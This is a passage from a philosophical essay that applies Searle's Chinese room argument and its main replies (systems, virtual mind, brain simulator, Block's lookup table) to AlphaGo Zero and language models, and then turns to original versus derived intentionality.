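If she were curious and patient, she might notice that one more entry is filled each time the sheets come back, and guess that she was taking part in some kind of contest. But she would have worked this out by thinking about the symbols, which the instructions don't ask her to do. Searle claims only that following the instructions wouldn't teach her this.

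The example bears on whether a machine "knows it is playing Go" in the senses of aboutness, recognition and conscious understanding, but not in the sense of skill. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Searle was willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, because he thought success at tasks was irrelevant to whether they have minds. So neither AlphaGo's record nor that of any stronger program can refute him.

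### The narrow argument

Searle drew two arguments from the room, which people often run together. One of them needs only the person who runs the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for Chinese, and for Go it would run like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Go such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Go.
2. A person could run that program without thereby coming to understand Go.
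3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Defenders of the systems reply accept that the woman in the room understands no Chinese, but deny that she is the system that would understand it.

Even if both premises are true, the argument proves only that running the program isn't enough for understanding, not that AlphaGo Zero fails to understand Go. A match struck in a vacuum doesn't light, so striking a match isn't enough to make fire, but most struck matches do light because there is oxygen around them. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero might have something besides its program that the woman lacks. To rule this out, Searle needs his further claim that the computer has nothing more than he has in the room. He can fairly use that claim against believers in strong AI, since they hold that nothing besides the program matters.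 He would have to argue for it against someone who thinks the machine's hardware or surroundings also matter.

### The broad argument

The other argument is meant to explain why the person in the room was bound to understand nothing. Searle published a version in 1984, and Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), presented it as a derivation from axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
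2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Searle calls programs "formal" because they specify operations on symbols without reference to any meaning. Turing's early theory of computers had rules such as "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1", and the zeros and ones could stand for anything the programmer liked. They could also be made of anything, and Searle's example is a computer built from old beer cans, strung together with wires and powered by windmills. He offers the premise about human minds as a reminder of something obvious. When he thinks about the last presidential election, words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them. He uses the Chinese room to support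 the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

If the broad argument is sound, it covers far more than the narrow one. It implies that no state of a Go program is about a group or a liberty just because of what the program does with it. A better program wouldn't help, because it would also be formal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the thought experiment as a counterexample to both behaviourism, the view that acting intelligently is all there is to being intelligent, and functionalism, the view that the right inner procedures are enough. The person in the room has the behaviour and the procedures but still doesn't understand Chinese.

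Searle holds that a machine could obviously think, since we are such machines. He allows that a digital computer could think too, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because brains also fit that description. In 1990 he called it "up for grabs" whether people could build a thinking thing out of other materials. He added the axiom that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He compared this to saying that an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. The comparison is fair, but engineers can measure an engine's power, whereas nobody knows which of the brain's powers matter. So the axiom gives us no way to tell whether a given machine has what it needs.

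Few critics dispute the premise that minds have contents. Searle lists, among the common replies to his argument, the view that there is no semantics anywhere and that brains only shuffle symbols as computers do. Someone who takes this view can reject his conclusion, but must accept that Lee Sedol's thoughts weren't about Go either. The serious disputes are about the other two premises.

### Recipes and cakes

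A program in the sense of a text is certainly formal. But nobody claims that a text understands Go. Daniel Dennett, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, notes that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even an addition. It has to be running, and then it is a physical process. During the match with Lee Sedol, voltages changed in AlphaGo's processors, and as a result a stone went down on a board in Seoul. Margaret Boden argues that because programs make machines do things, they have a "toehold in semantics", though the meaning comes from what they cause and not from what they name. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody:

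1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is absurd, because the crumbliness comes from carrying out the recipe. Searle's derivation has the same gap. It may show that the text of a program is not enough for a mind, but it doesn't follow that a machine running the program has no mind.

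Searle answered that the formal program has no causal power of its own except to produce the next stage of the process while the machine is running. In his view, everything else the machine can do is due to what it is made of, and the same program could always be run on something that lacks those powers, such as a system of water pipes. The parody is vulnerable to this answer. A cook who followed the steps of a cake recipe with sand and glue would not get a cake, because the result depends heavily on the chemistry of flour and eggs. Recipes specify their ingredients, but strong AI is the view that any material will do for a mind, so its defenders can't appeal to what the material contributes.

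Some properties, unlike crumbliness, depend on organisation rather than material. A clock keeps time because of how its parts affect one another, whether they are brass or wood. AlphaGo's program would likewise win real games of Go on any hardware that ran it fast enough. Searle's comparisons are all with processes that depend on particular chemistry. He points out that nobody can drive a car on simulated combustion or digest a pizza by simulating a stomach. If understanding Go is like digestion, a program can only simulate it, but if it is like keeping time, the right causal organisation is enough, so a program that fully simulated it would understand Go.

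Neither of Searle's arguments settles which comparison is right, though he does offer some evidence from biology. He describes how the peptide angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, where certain neurons then fire and cause certain kinds of thirst. This shows that brains produce thirst by a specific chemical route, but not that the route is essential, and Searle says that other materials might work. Unlike Searle, Dennett thinks programming is precisely what could give something a mind, although he considers it unlikely that the right programs could run on anything except organic brains. In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that whether something is running a program depends on an observer's interpretation.

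### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland criticize Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. They agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they say that the premise already carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion and that he can't claim to know it. Researchers in traditional AI hypothesized that the right arrangement of symbol manipulations, connected in the right way to inputs and outputs, would produce real mental states. By assuming that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, Searle assumes that their hypothesis is false.

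The Churchlands illustrate this with an argument that someone might have made in the 1860s, soon after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

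To support the claim about forces, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, he is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. Maxwell's best reply would have been that the man is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the waves are far too long and too weak for the human eye. People in the 1860s would probably have laughed at this reply, but it would have been correct. The Churchlands think Searle likewise relies on our ignorance, since nobody yet understands meaning and thought well enough to tell whether they are present in the Chinese room.

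Searle replied that the cases differ because the account of light is a causal account of a physical thing, which physicists could investigate further, while symbols, considered just as symbols, have no physical properties to investigate. We already know everything relevant about zeros and ones, he said. He also complained that the Churchlands had misunderstood strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program must be thinking, not that it might turn out to be. This doesn't damage the analogy, because Maxwell's hypothesis was also about what must be so. If light is an electromagnetic wave, the man with the magnet must be producing something of the same kind.

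The luminous room shows that an argument of Searle's form can fail, and that failing to find understanding in the Chinese room is weak evidence that there is none. It gives no reason to think that syntax does produce semantics. Maxwell could support his theory by showing that the waves it predicted travelled at the measured speed of light, but believers in strong AI have no comparable evidence.

Searle answered the charge that he was assuming his conclusion by saying that he had hardly argued for the premise because it was a logical truth. Suppose, he wrote, that the man in the Chinese room gets bored and interprets the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window takes them for stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols favours Chinese over chess or the stock market, so they have no meaning of their own.

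Reinterpreting a system is harder than this suggests. If the man assigned chess moves to the characters at random, the result would almost certainly be a jumble of illegal moves rather than a game of chess. An interpretation has to fit the pattern of what the system does, and most don't. In the case of Go, even an interpretation that fits perfectly may still be Go. Suppose we read the grids in the Go room as a theatre with 361 seats, in which supporters of two parties take turns sitting down and a connected block has to leave when no seat next to it is free. Everything that AlphaGo Zero computes about stones is then true of the audience, but this is arguably still Go, with people in place of stones.

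Searle can still reply that a mathematician could read the same grids as sets of points on a lattice, with no game involved. The pattern of symbols does not determine which reading is correct. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a Go program recognizes it is playing a game than against the claim that its symbols are about Go. The symbols may correspond fairly closely to the structure of Go even if it remains open whether anyone is playing.

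Calling the premise a logical truth also creates a problem for Searle. He says that at one level syntax isn't enough for meaning by definition, because "syntax" just means those elements that have no meaning in themselves. If so, the premise is safe from the Churchlands, and he doesn't need the Chinese room to support it. But then his other premise, that programs are formal, has to establish that a running computer has nothing but syntax in this strict sense, with no meaning arising from what its states cause or what causes them. Dennett, Boden and Chalmers dispute this. If Searle uses "syntax" more loosely, to cover the physical workings of a running computer, it is no longer a logical truth that syntax can't be enough for meaning. The critics' strongest objection is that no single sense of "syntax" makes both premises true, as his argument requires.

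### Rules that nobody wrote

People wrote Searle's rule book, just as Schank's group wrote the restaurant script by hand and IBM's engineers chose which features of a position Deep Blue would score. The numbers in AlphaGo Zero's network came from millions of games of self-play instead, and those in its middle layers have no labels such as "liberty" or "ladder". Some philosophers have thought that Searle's argument does not apply to such networks. The Churchlands had little hope for traditional AI because they thought it used the wrong architecture, but they expected more from systems modelled on the brain. Andy Clark, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that Searle was right about Schank's programs and wrong about neural networks.

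Searle denied that neural networks escape the Chinese room argument. In 1990 he replaced the room with a gym full of men who speak only English, each of whom does the work of one node in a network. Together they produce correct Chinese answers, but none of them understands a word of Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the whole gym to learn what the words mean. He added that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can carry out any computation that a parallel network can. He dismissed neural networks in a few sentences for the same reason in his review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. The Churchlands suggested that a large enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, as a brain has features that its neurons lack. Searle granted that this was possible but said it would have nothing to do with computation.

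Two machines can compute the same results through very different steps, so equivalent results don't settle whether the machines are alike in other ways. Searle doesn't need to rely on that equivalence, because the woman in the Go room was already running a neural network and following its own steps, one multiplication at a time. On his view, her arithmetic on the weights is still formal manipulation, because she can do all of it without knowing what any number stands for.

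If the argument works against a program that somebody wrote, it also works against one that was learned, because she could carry out the training too. She would start with random numbers in the books, play both sides of millions of games without knowing that they were games, and adjust the numbers by a formula after each batch. At the end she would have a superhuman Go program but would understand no more than when she started.

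The origin of the rules does matter to another part of Searle's case, his claim that a computer's symbols mean something only because programmers and users give them a meaning. DeepMind decided that a 1 on a certain grid would stand for a stone, but nobody decided what the numbers in the middle layers would stand for, even if some of them are about liberties. Searle would say that these numbers are about nothing until someone interprets them. His critics can answer that training gave the numbers a function, which might be a source of meaning that he overlooked.

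Language models return the debate to Searle's original example, a program that converses in Chinese. As late as 2001, Robert Damper called the argument useless because such a program was science fiction, but language models can now hold these conversations. A person who ran a language model by hand would receive and return numbers that stand for pieces of words, so she couldn't follow a conversation about Go even in her own language. For Searle, then, a language model that explains what an atari is understands nothing, just like a Go program that can't name the game.

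Asking a language model whether it understands doesn't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words. Asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT said yes and added that it didn't truly understand meaning in the human sense. People make both claims in the kind of text such models learn from, so one would expect both answers whether or not the model understood the question.

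## Functional organisation: the replies to the Chinese room

Most of Searle's critics agree that the person in the room understands no Chinese, but they think Searle is looking for understanding in the wrong place. Functionalism gives them a reason, because if a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, finding it requires looking at everything that gives it that role. When AlphaGo Zero's network outputs 0.9 for a position, the number works as an estimate that the player to move is winning, since training tied high numbers to wins and the search uses the number to choose moves. With neither connection, the same number wouldn't be an estimate of anything.

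The woman in the Go room calculates such numbers and copies them to the places given in her instructions. A number can play its role without her knowing what that role is. A functionalist asking whether anything in the room understands Go will therefore study how the weights, tallies and steps fit together, and will be no more interested in her than in a computer's processor.

### The systems reply

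According to the systems reply, the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, compares the person to a computer's central processor, which is just one chip among many. He says that if computers ever think, their processors won't think, but will be parts of systems that do.

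Searle was almost embarrassed to answer this reply, because he found it incredible that a person might not understand Chinese while the combination of that person and some bits of paper did. According to a critical letter in The New York Review of Books, the phrase "bits of paper" makes the addition sound trivial. In the Go room, the paper holds about 24 million weights and a record of every line of play the search has tried. All the skill is in the paper, since someone else could take over from the woman halfway through choosing a move and the room would still choose the same move.

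In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) estimates that a person working by rote would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent talk. He locates the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on all that paper, not in the person's brain.

Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. The woman could likewise memorise AlphaGo Zero's weights, do the calculations in her head, and win a game she has never heard of by calling out numbers.

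The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow. Damper discusses two of his examples in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*. A clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan even though his organisation has some, so what is true of the man in the room need not be true of the room. When the man has memorised everything, the inference is from what is true of the whole man to what is true of a part of him, and this can fail too. Copeland imagines fanatical AI researchers who take over part of a man's brain and use it, without his knowledge, to solve tensor equations. The man can't solve such equations, but part of him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more ordinary version of Copeland's example, in which parts of our brains solve such equations whenever we catch a cricket ball.

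Damper objects that an organisation can own things only because company law allows it, which has no parallel in the room, and that the stolen brain is wildly implausible. But Copeland needs these examples only to show that a form of inference is invalid, and one possible counterexample is enough for that, however strange it is.

Block agrees that memorising the system changes less than Searle thinks. The scratch paper is harder to see once it is in the man's memory, but he still has to copy from one mental page to another. Block concludes that, if the systems reply was right about the room, the man's body now houses two thinking systems, an English one and a Chinese one, and the English one is unaware of the other's thoughts. To separate them, Block imagines that the man does the simulation as a job from nine to five. If someone addresses him in English during working hours, he follows the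 program and asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five he stops and becomes an ordinary English speaker again. If he resigns to become a magician, the Chinese system disappears. If the Chinese system decides to become a magician, its plans are suspended each evening until he returns to work. This is why Block says that the man implements the Chinese system and not the other way round.

Searle had anticipated the suggestion that there are two subsystems. He wrote that the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man notices while he follows the rules. The dispute is about whether there is anything more to the Chinese system, and his not noticing it can't settle that.

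Searle's better argument was that a stomach also processes information at some level of description. If a suitable input, output and program were enough for understanding, he saw no principled way to deny that stomachs and livers understand. A functionalist can fairly reply that only certain programs count, and that no stomach turns questions into sensible answers or Go positions into good moves. But the functionalist must then say which programs count and why.

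Block divides the systems reply into a negative claim, that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system fails to understand it, and a positive claim, that the system does understand it. Copeland's examples establish the negative claim, which is enough to defeat Searle's narrow argument against strong AI, but they don't support the positive claim. Searle complained that his opponents simply insist that the system must understand, and his complaint is right as applied to the positive claim. Block thinks we will believe that the system understands Chinese only to the extent that we find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible on other grounds.

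### Virtual minds

Some critics think a running program may create a new mind, distinct from both the person who runs it and the whole system of person and paper, and that this mind, not the system, would be what understands Chinese. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, suggested this "virtual mind" reply when Searle's paper first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Such minds are often compared to characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither description fits the console.

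David Cole supports the reply by adding detail to the conversation, which Searle left vague. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or say what he ate, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle.

Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different memories and opinions, and deny any knowledge of the other language. If there are minds behind the answers, there seem to be two. Since these minds have incompatible properties, they can't both be identical with the one person or system that produces the answers. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

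Cole's argument works only if the answers are evidence of minds. A novelist can answer letters as two characters who have never met and disagree about everything, though one mind writes all the answers. The man in the room isn't making anything up, so the comparison doesn't refute Cole, but it shows that two consistent sets of answers needn't come from two minds. The same question arises in practice with language models, because one network can answer as a patient Go teacher and then as a beginner who has never heard of *atari*. If Cole is right, we should ask whether the teacher, rather than the network, understands Go. Perhaps neither character understands anything, and the network has merely learned how such people write.

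John Haugeland, who thought that computers don't give a damn, nevertheless rejected Searle's answer to the systems reply. He pointed out that Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out the operations that a theory says are enough to create *another* mind. The theory doesn't predict that Searle would share that mind's understanding, because he only implements it, so his failure to understand Chinese is what we should expect if the theory is true.

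The philosopher Tim Maudlin took a similar view in a 1989 paper that was mainly an attack on the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. He wrote that Searle "has done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". The physicist Roger Penrose replied that it is very implausible that a disembodied understanding should accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness at all. Penrose may be right, but showing that the idea is implausible falls well short of the refutation Searle claimed.

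### Water pipes, gyms and artificial neurons

Defenders of the brain simulator reply imagine a different program, one that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story and answers questions about it. They argue that if we deny that the machine understands the story, we must also deny that she does.

Searle found the brain simulator reply odd coming from a believer in strong AI, since the view's appeal was that we could learn how the mind works without studying the brain. He then replaced the paper with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and after the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, Searle says, because the simulation copies the order in which neurons fire but not their power to produce mental states.

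The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Searle has changed his evidence here. In the original room, he could report that he didn't understand Chinese. Now he relies on our sense that plumbing doesn't understand anything, though we have no experience of plumbing with billions of valves. Ray Kurzweil thinks the argument would also count against brains, which work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

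Copeland's objection applies even more directly to Searle's Chinese gym than to the room, because the ignorance of the men in the gym implies nothing about the gym as a whole. Other writers had already used crowds in similar examples. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which neurons activate one another in a brain, and asked whether the nation as a whole could be in pain when nobody in it was.

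Cole reversed these examples by supposing that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons know that chemicals wash over them and that they squirt chemicals at their neighbours, but none of them knows English. They would probably find it absurd that this squirting could produce someone who does. We know they would be wrong, so the men in the gym might be wrong too.

A different line of argument starts with someone who plainly understands and changes them slowly. Suppose surgeons replace Lee Sedol's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. He goes on playing and talking about Go as before. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that Searle's view seems to imply that at some stage Lee would "stop meaning anything" by his words, though neither his friends nor his opponents could tell. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version,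 the patient is called Otto, and Searle controls the artificial neurons by radio from the Chinese room. Will Otto notice a difference, and if so, when?

David Chalmers has argued that it is hard to believe anything would change. If Lee's understanding stopped with one particular chip, a tiny change would have an enormous effect. If it faded, he would be sincere, alert and rational, yet increasingly wrong about his own mind. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a similar patient who goes blind as the chips go in and hears his own voice, beyond his control, report that he can see. It isn't clear that Searle can accept this possibility if the chips reproduce everything the neurons did, because the patient's horror would then have no effect on any part of his brain.

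The replacement argument gives functionalists their best reason to think that silicon is no obstacle to understanding. But it applies to a machine that copies a human brain cell by cell, and AlphaGo Zero matches Lee Sedol only in producing good moves. Someone could accept that a silicon copy of Lee would understand Go and still deny that AlphaGo Zero does. Andy Clark's version of functionalism, "microfunctionalism", allows for this because he looks for the right organisation at a fine-grained level, such as a neural network's. A program with the same outputs as Lee but different inner workings needn't understand Go.

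### Behaviour as evidence, and intuition as evidence

We judge from other people's behaviour that they understand. According to the other minds reply, we should therefore say the same of a computer that performs equally well. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He said understanding can't be just computation and its output, because these could exist without it.

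The Chinese room was meant to show that computational processes and their output could exist without understanding, so Searle's answer to the other minds reply is only as good as that argument. He also discussed a robot with a simulated brain that behaves like a human being. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind, but only until we learned that it ran on a formal program. He wrote that we credit dogs and apes with minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves.

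Critics ask Searle about aliens who speak fluently but have a biology nothing like ours. He allowed that such creatures might have minds, but if behaviour can be perfect without understanding, nobody could tell from their speech whether they did. Some critics add that natural selection couldn't have favoured real understanding over a perfect imitation. Searle could answer that selection favoured useful behaviour, and that in animals the brain processes that produce this behaviour also produce understanding.

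The other minds reply gives different degrees of support to the claims that AlphaGo and a language model understand Go. Winning is only a small part of the evidence that Lee Sedol understands the game, since he can also teach it, discuss his mistakes and recognise a board in a shop window. AlphaGo does none of these other things. A language model can do some of them, though LoGos, the Go-trained model, often applied the word "atari" to moves that weren't atari.

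The remaining objection is that the argument rests on an intuition we have no reason to trust. In 1980 Block wrote that the argument's force depends on "intuitions that certain entities do not think", and that evidence can sometimes overrule such intuitions. Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump". Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

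Damper doubts Searle's claim to know what it would be like to have memorised the entire program, because nobody has done anything remotely similar. He recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he came to understand multiplication as he used them. He admits that a child at school has a teacher and real problems to solve, which the man in the room lacks.

Several critics object that the room is too slow. Pinker compares it with the slow-moving magnet in the Churchlands' dark room, and thinks that the man likewise calculates too slowly for us to recognise understanding. Dennett goes further and holds that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time won't survive. Maudlin disagrees, and many functionalists would too, since a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one. If extraterrestrials thought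 a thousand times faster than we do, that wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages. Similarly, a Go move that took 400,000 years to choose would be as good as the same move chosen quickly, even though the player would lose on time.

These doubts count against Searle's confidence that nothing in the room understands. They count equally against anyone who finds it obvious that something does.

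### A table that plays Go

Functionalists can deny that a machine understands even if it behaves well, and they should deny it of one that Block described. The machine is designed to pass a one-hour typed Turing test. People type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though more than astronomical. Block supposes that programmers write down everything a judge could type first and one sensible reply to each, then everything the judge could type next and a reply to that, and so on until the hour is up. They keep the replies consistent by imagining what Block's Aunt Bubbles would say. During the test, the machine looks up the stored reply to whatever the judge types.

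The machine only has to find the conversation so far and print the next line. It does as well as Aunt Bubbles would, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a juke-box", since its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. Nobody could build it, but Block's target is the claim that intelligence *means* passing the test, and a conceivable machine is enough to refute that. He objects that looking up an answer is an unintelligent way to produce it, whether a person or a machine does it, and he denies that this is prejudice against machines that work differently from us.

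The table also weakens the other minds reply, because it shows that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Good behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence in the real world, where no such table could exist.

A similar table for Go would list every legal position with a good move beside it. Each of the 361 intersections can be black, white or empty, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Only about 1% are legal, which leaves roughly 10¹⁷⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if every atom stored one entry, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ universes.

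A table indexed by board position alone isn't quite enough, because Go forbids certain repetitions. Block's design avoids this problem by storing whole game histories. In a game of 150 moves, the opponent has about 75 turns with about 250 choices at each, and the table needs only one reply to each choice. That gives 250⁷⁵ histories, or about 10¹⁸⁰.

AlphaGo Zero can't be a table of this kind. If each of the 24 million weights in its smaller network held the answer to one position, they would cover fewer than one legal position in 10¹⁶². Most of the network's layers apply the same weights at every intersection, so training on a shape in one corner also affects how the network responds to that shape elsewhere. A change to one weight slightly alters its responses to a great many positions, whereas deleting one line of a table would spoil the reply to only one. The program's search also works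 out the consequences of moves that nobody has played.

But being more than a table isn't enough for understanding. A short program that followed every line of play to the end wouldn't be a table either, and it would play perfectly if given an impossible amount of time. It is hard to say whether such a program would be intelligent, let alone whether any of its states would be about Go. Unlike that program, AlphaGo Zero judges positions without playing them out. Whether this is more than a useful shortcut depends on what the numbers inside the network do. The worry about stored answers is more realistic for a language model. It can't contain Block's table either, but people have explained what an *atari* is many times in the kind of text it learned from, so it may need little more than recall to give a good explanation.

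### What the player would be

If the operator isn't the player, a functionalist still has to say what is. A computer chip is a poor candidate, because it does the same job as the woman in the Go room. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Replacing one of them with another of the same kind between moves would not have changed how AlphaGo chose its next move.

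The network alone is a better candidate, since it plays strong Go when it picks its most probable move. But it responds to each position separately and can't check whether a promising move fails. With the search added, the program can initially give a move a high probability, search the continuations, and choose another move if they go badly. This is the sort of causal role a functionalist has in mind when describing a player who considers a move and rejects it, and only the network and the search together have it.

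A supporter of the virtual mind reply would say that the player is the pattern of activity these parts produce, which could continue on different hardware. Each player would have to be a particular run of the program rather than the program in general, because DeepMind could run two copies in two matches, and one could win while the other lost.

Self-play is harder to describe because a single network chooses the moves for both colours, and a position that it scores at 0.6 when Black is to move is equally bad for White. By Cole's reasoning about the Chinese and Korean speakers, Black and White must be two players because they have incompatible goals. But AlphaGo Zero seems closer to one person who plays both sides of a practice game, looking at the board from each side in turn, since it has no separate memories or beliefs for each colour. The best candidate in self-play is therefore one player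 who takes both sides, and in a match it is the network and search together, for as long as that run of the program lasts. Block's doubts about consciousness would apply in both cases. He suspects that consciousness may depend on how a system physically carries out its processing, in which case a system could have the right organisation for Go and still experience nothing.

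## Original and derived intentionality: what makes a state about Go

When AlphaGo Zero's network outputs 0.9 for a position, the number functions as a forecast of a win in the program's search. A mark on a scoresheet also has a role in a game, but it is about Go only because people use it to keep score. Lee Sedol's thought that he is winning seems different, because it is about Go without anyone having to interpret it. We need to know where aboutness comes from to decide whether a Go program has states like Lee's thought or only states like the mark.

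### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle uses thirst to explain the difference between original and derived intentionality. Someone who has drunk nothing all day and says "I am thirsty" reports a state she really has. The state is about something, since thirst is partly a desire to drink. Its intentionality is original, or "intrinsic" in Searle's term, because the state has it without anyone interpreting it. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use those sounds and letters that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener may say "my lawn is thirsty", but the lawn wants nothing and only behaves as if it did. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and doesn't count it as a kind of intentionality at all.

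Derived intentionality, by contrast, is real, because the French sentence does mean something. Block points out that we have a lot of freedom in assigning it. We could decide tomorrow that a name will stand for a different person, but we can't decide what somebody else's thoughts are about. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which applies Searle's distinction to language models, leaves open what original intentionality is physically, so a person can believe in it without believing in anything beyond the brain.

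The grids that AlphaGo Zero receives have derived intentionality, because DeepMind decided that a 1 would stand for a stone and could have used a 0. What a program "wants" is harder to classify. *Searle*, a set of lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, discusses a chess computer that "wants to take the bishop", and credits it with at most an intentionality that depends on its programmers'. The computer's "wanting" may not have even that. The move on its screen has derived intentionality because people agree on what the notation means, but the "wanting" isn't a symbol that anyone interprets, so it looks like as-if intentionality, as with the thirst of Searle's lawn.

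Talk of a machine's goals or memory can be useful without being literally true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current AI systems can be described as if they had goals and memory, but holds that a claim of real intentionality needs evidence independent of how well those descriptions fit.

### One program, two games

The same computation can often be read as being about different things. In a game called Fifteen, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, and neither may pick a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. It doesn't look like noughts and crosses until someone writes the numbers in a grid:

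| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Each row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* shows that no other three numbers from 1 to 9 do, so the eight winning sets in Fifteen are exactly the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses.

Suppose Ann picks 5, Ben 7, Ann 2, Ben 8 and Ann 4. Ann can now win with either 9 (2 + 4 + 9 = 15) or 6 (4 + 5 + 6 = 15), and Ben can take only one of them. On the grid, Ann has the centre and both left-hand corners, and threatens to complete the left column and a diagonal. Wild Maths' *Playing the same Game* calls such games isomorphic, meaning that each translates exactly into the other.

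Suppose a program has nine memory cells, each marked "mine", "yours" or "free", and a stored list of the eight winning sets. It takes in a number and gives one back. It plays noughts and crosses if we connect it to a screen that draws a grid, and Fifteen if we connect it to one that lists numbers. Swapping the screens doesn't change the program, so nothing in the program alone seems to determine which game it plays.

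The psychologist John Michon, quoted in ideonexus' *Numerical Tic-Tac-Toe*, thought the two games were likely to differ psychologically for human players, because Fifteen calls for adding and subtracting and tic-tac-toe for a picture of the board. Programs can differ in this way too. A program that finds its winning move by adding two of its numbers and subtracting the total from 15 is easier to describe as playing Fifteen, even if its screen shows a grid. So a program's inner workings sometimes favour one reading, but those of the program with the stored list don't.

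Because a game's rules concern only structure, we could plausibly say that people who use numbers and people who use crosses are playing the same game. That answer doesn't work for a case in Jerry Fodor's *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), which criticises the idea that a computer's terms get their meaning from the machine instructions into which they translate. Fodor imagined one program that simulates a game of chess and another that simulates the Six-Day War of 1967. The programmers' version of the first refers to bishops and pawns, and that of the second to tanks and infantry, but by an unlikely accident the machine-language versions might be identical. Two computers running them would then go through the same steps. Yet the war program could be wrong about the war, for instance by sending a column of tanks down the wrong road, while the chess program made no mistake.

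Suppose a Go player and a general use identical copies of AlphaGo Zero, the player for Go and the general to model encirclements, with stones as units and liberties as supply routes. When both copies output a value of 0.9, that value may be right about the game but badly wrong about the campaign. So a system's structure alone doesn't determine everything its states are about.

Rapaport, in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, asks whether a chess program and a war-game simulator that follow the same procedure are one algorithm or two. They are one if an algorithm is just a procedure, "do P", but two if it includes a purpose, "in order to accomplish G, do P". Someone who wants to buy a chess program needs to know its purpose, but the machine doesn't, because it can complete the task by following the procedure blindly. AlphaGo Zero would therefore play equally well whether or not any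 of its states had original intentionality about Go, so we can't tell from its victories whether any did.

### Whether a wall can play Go

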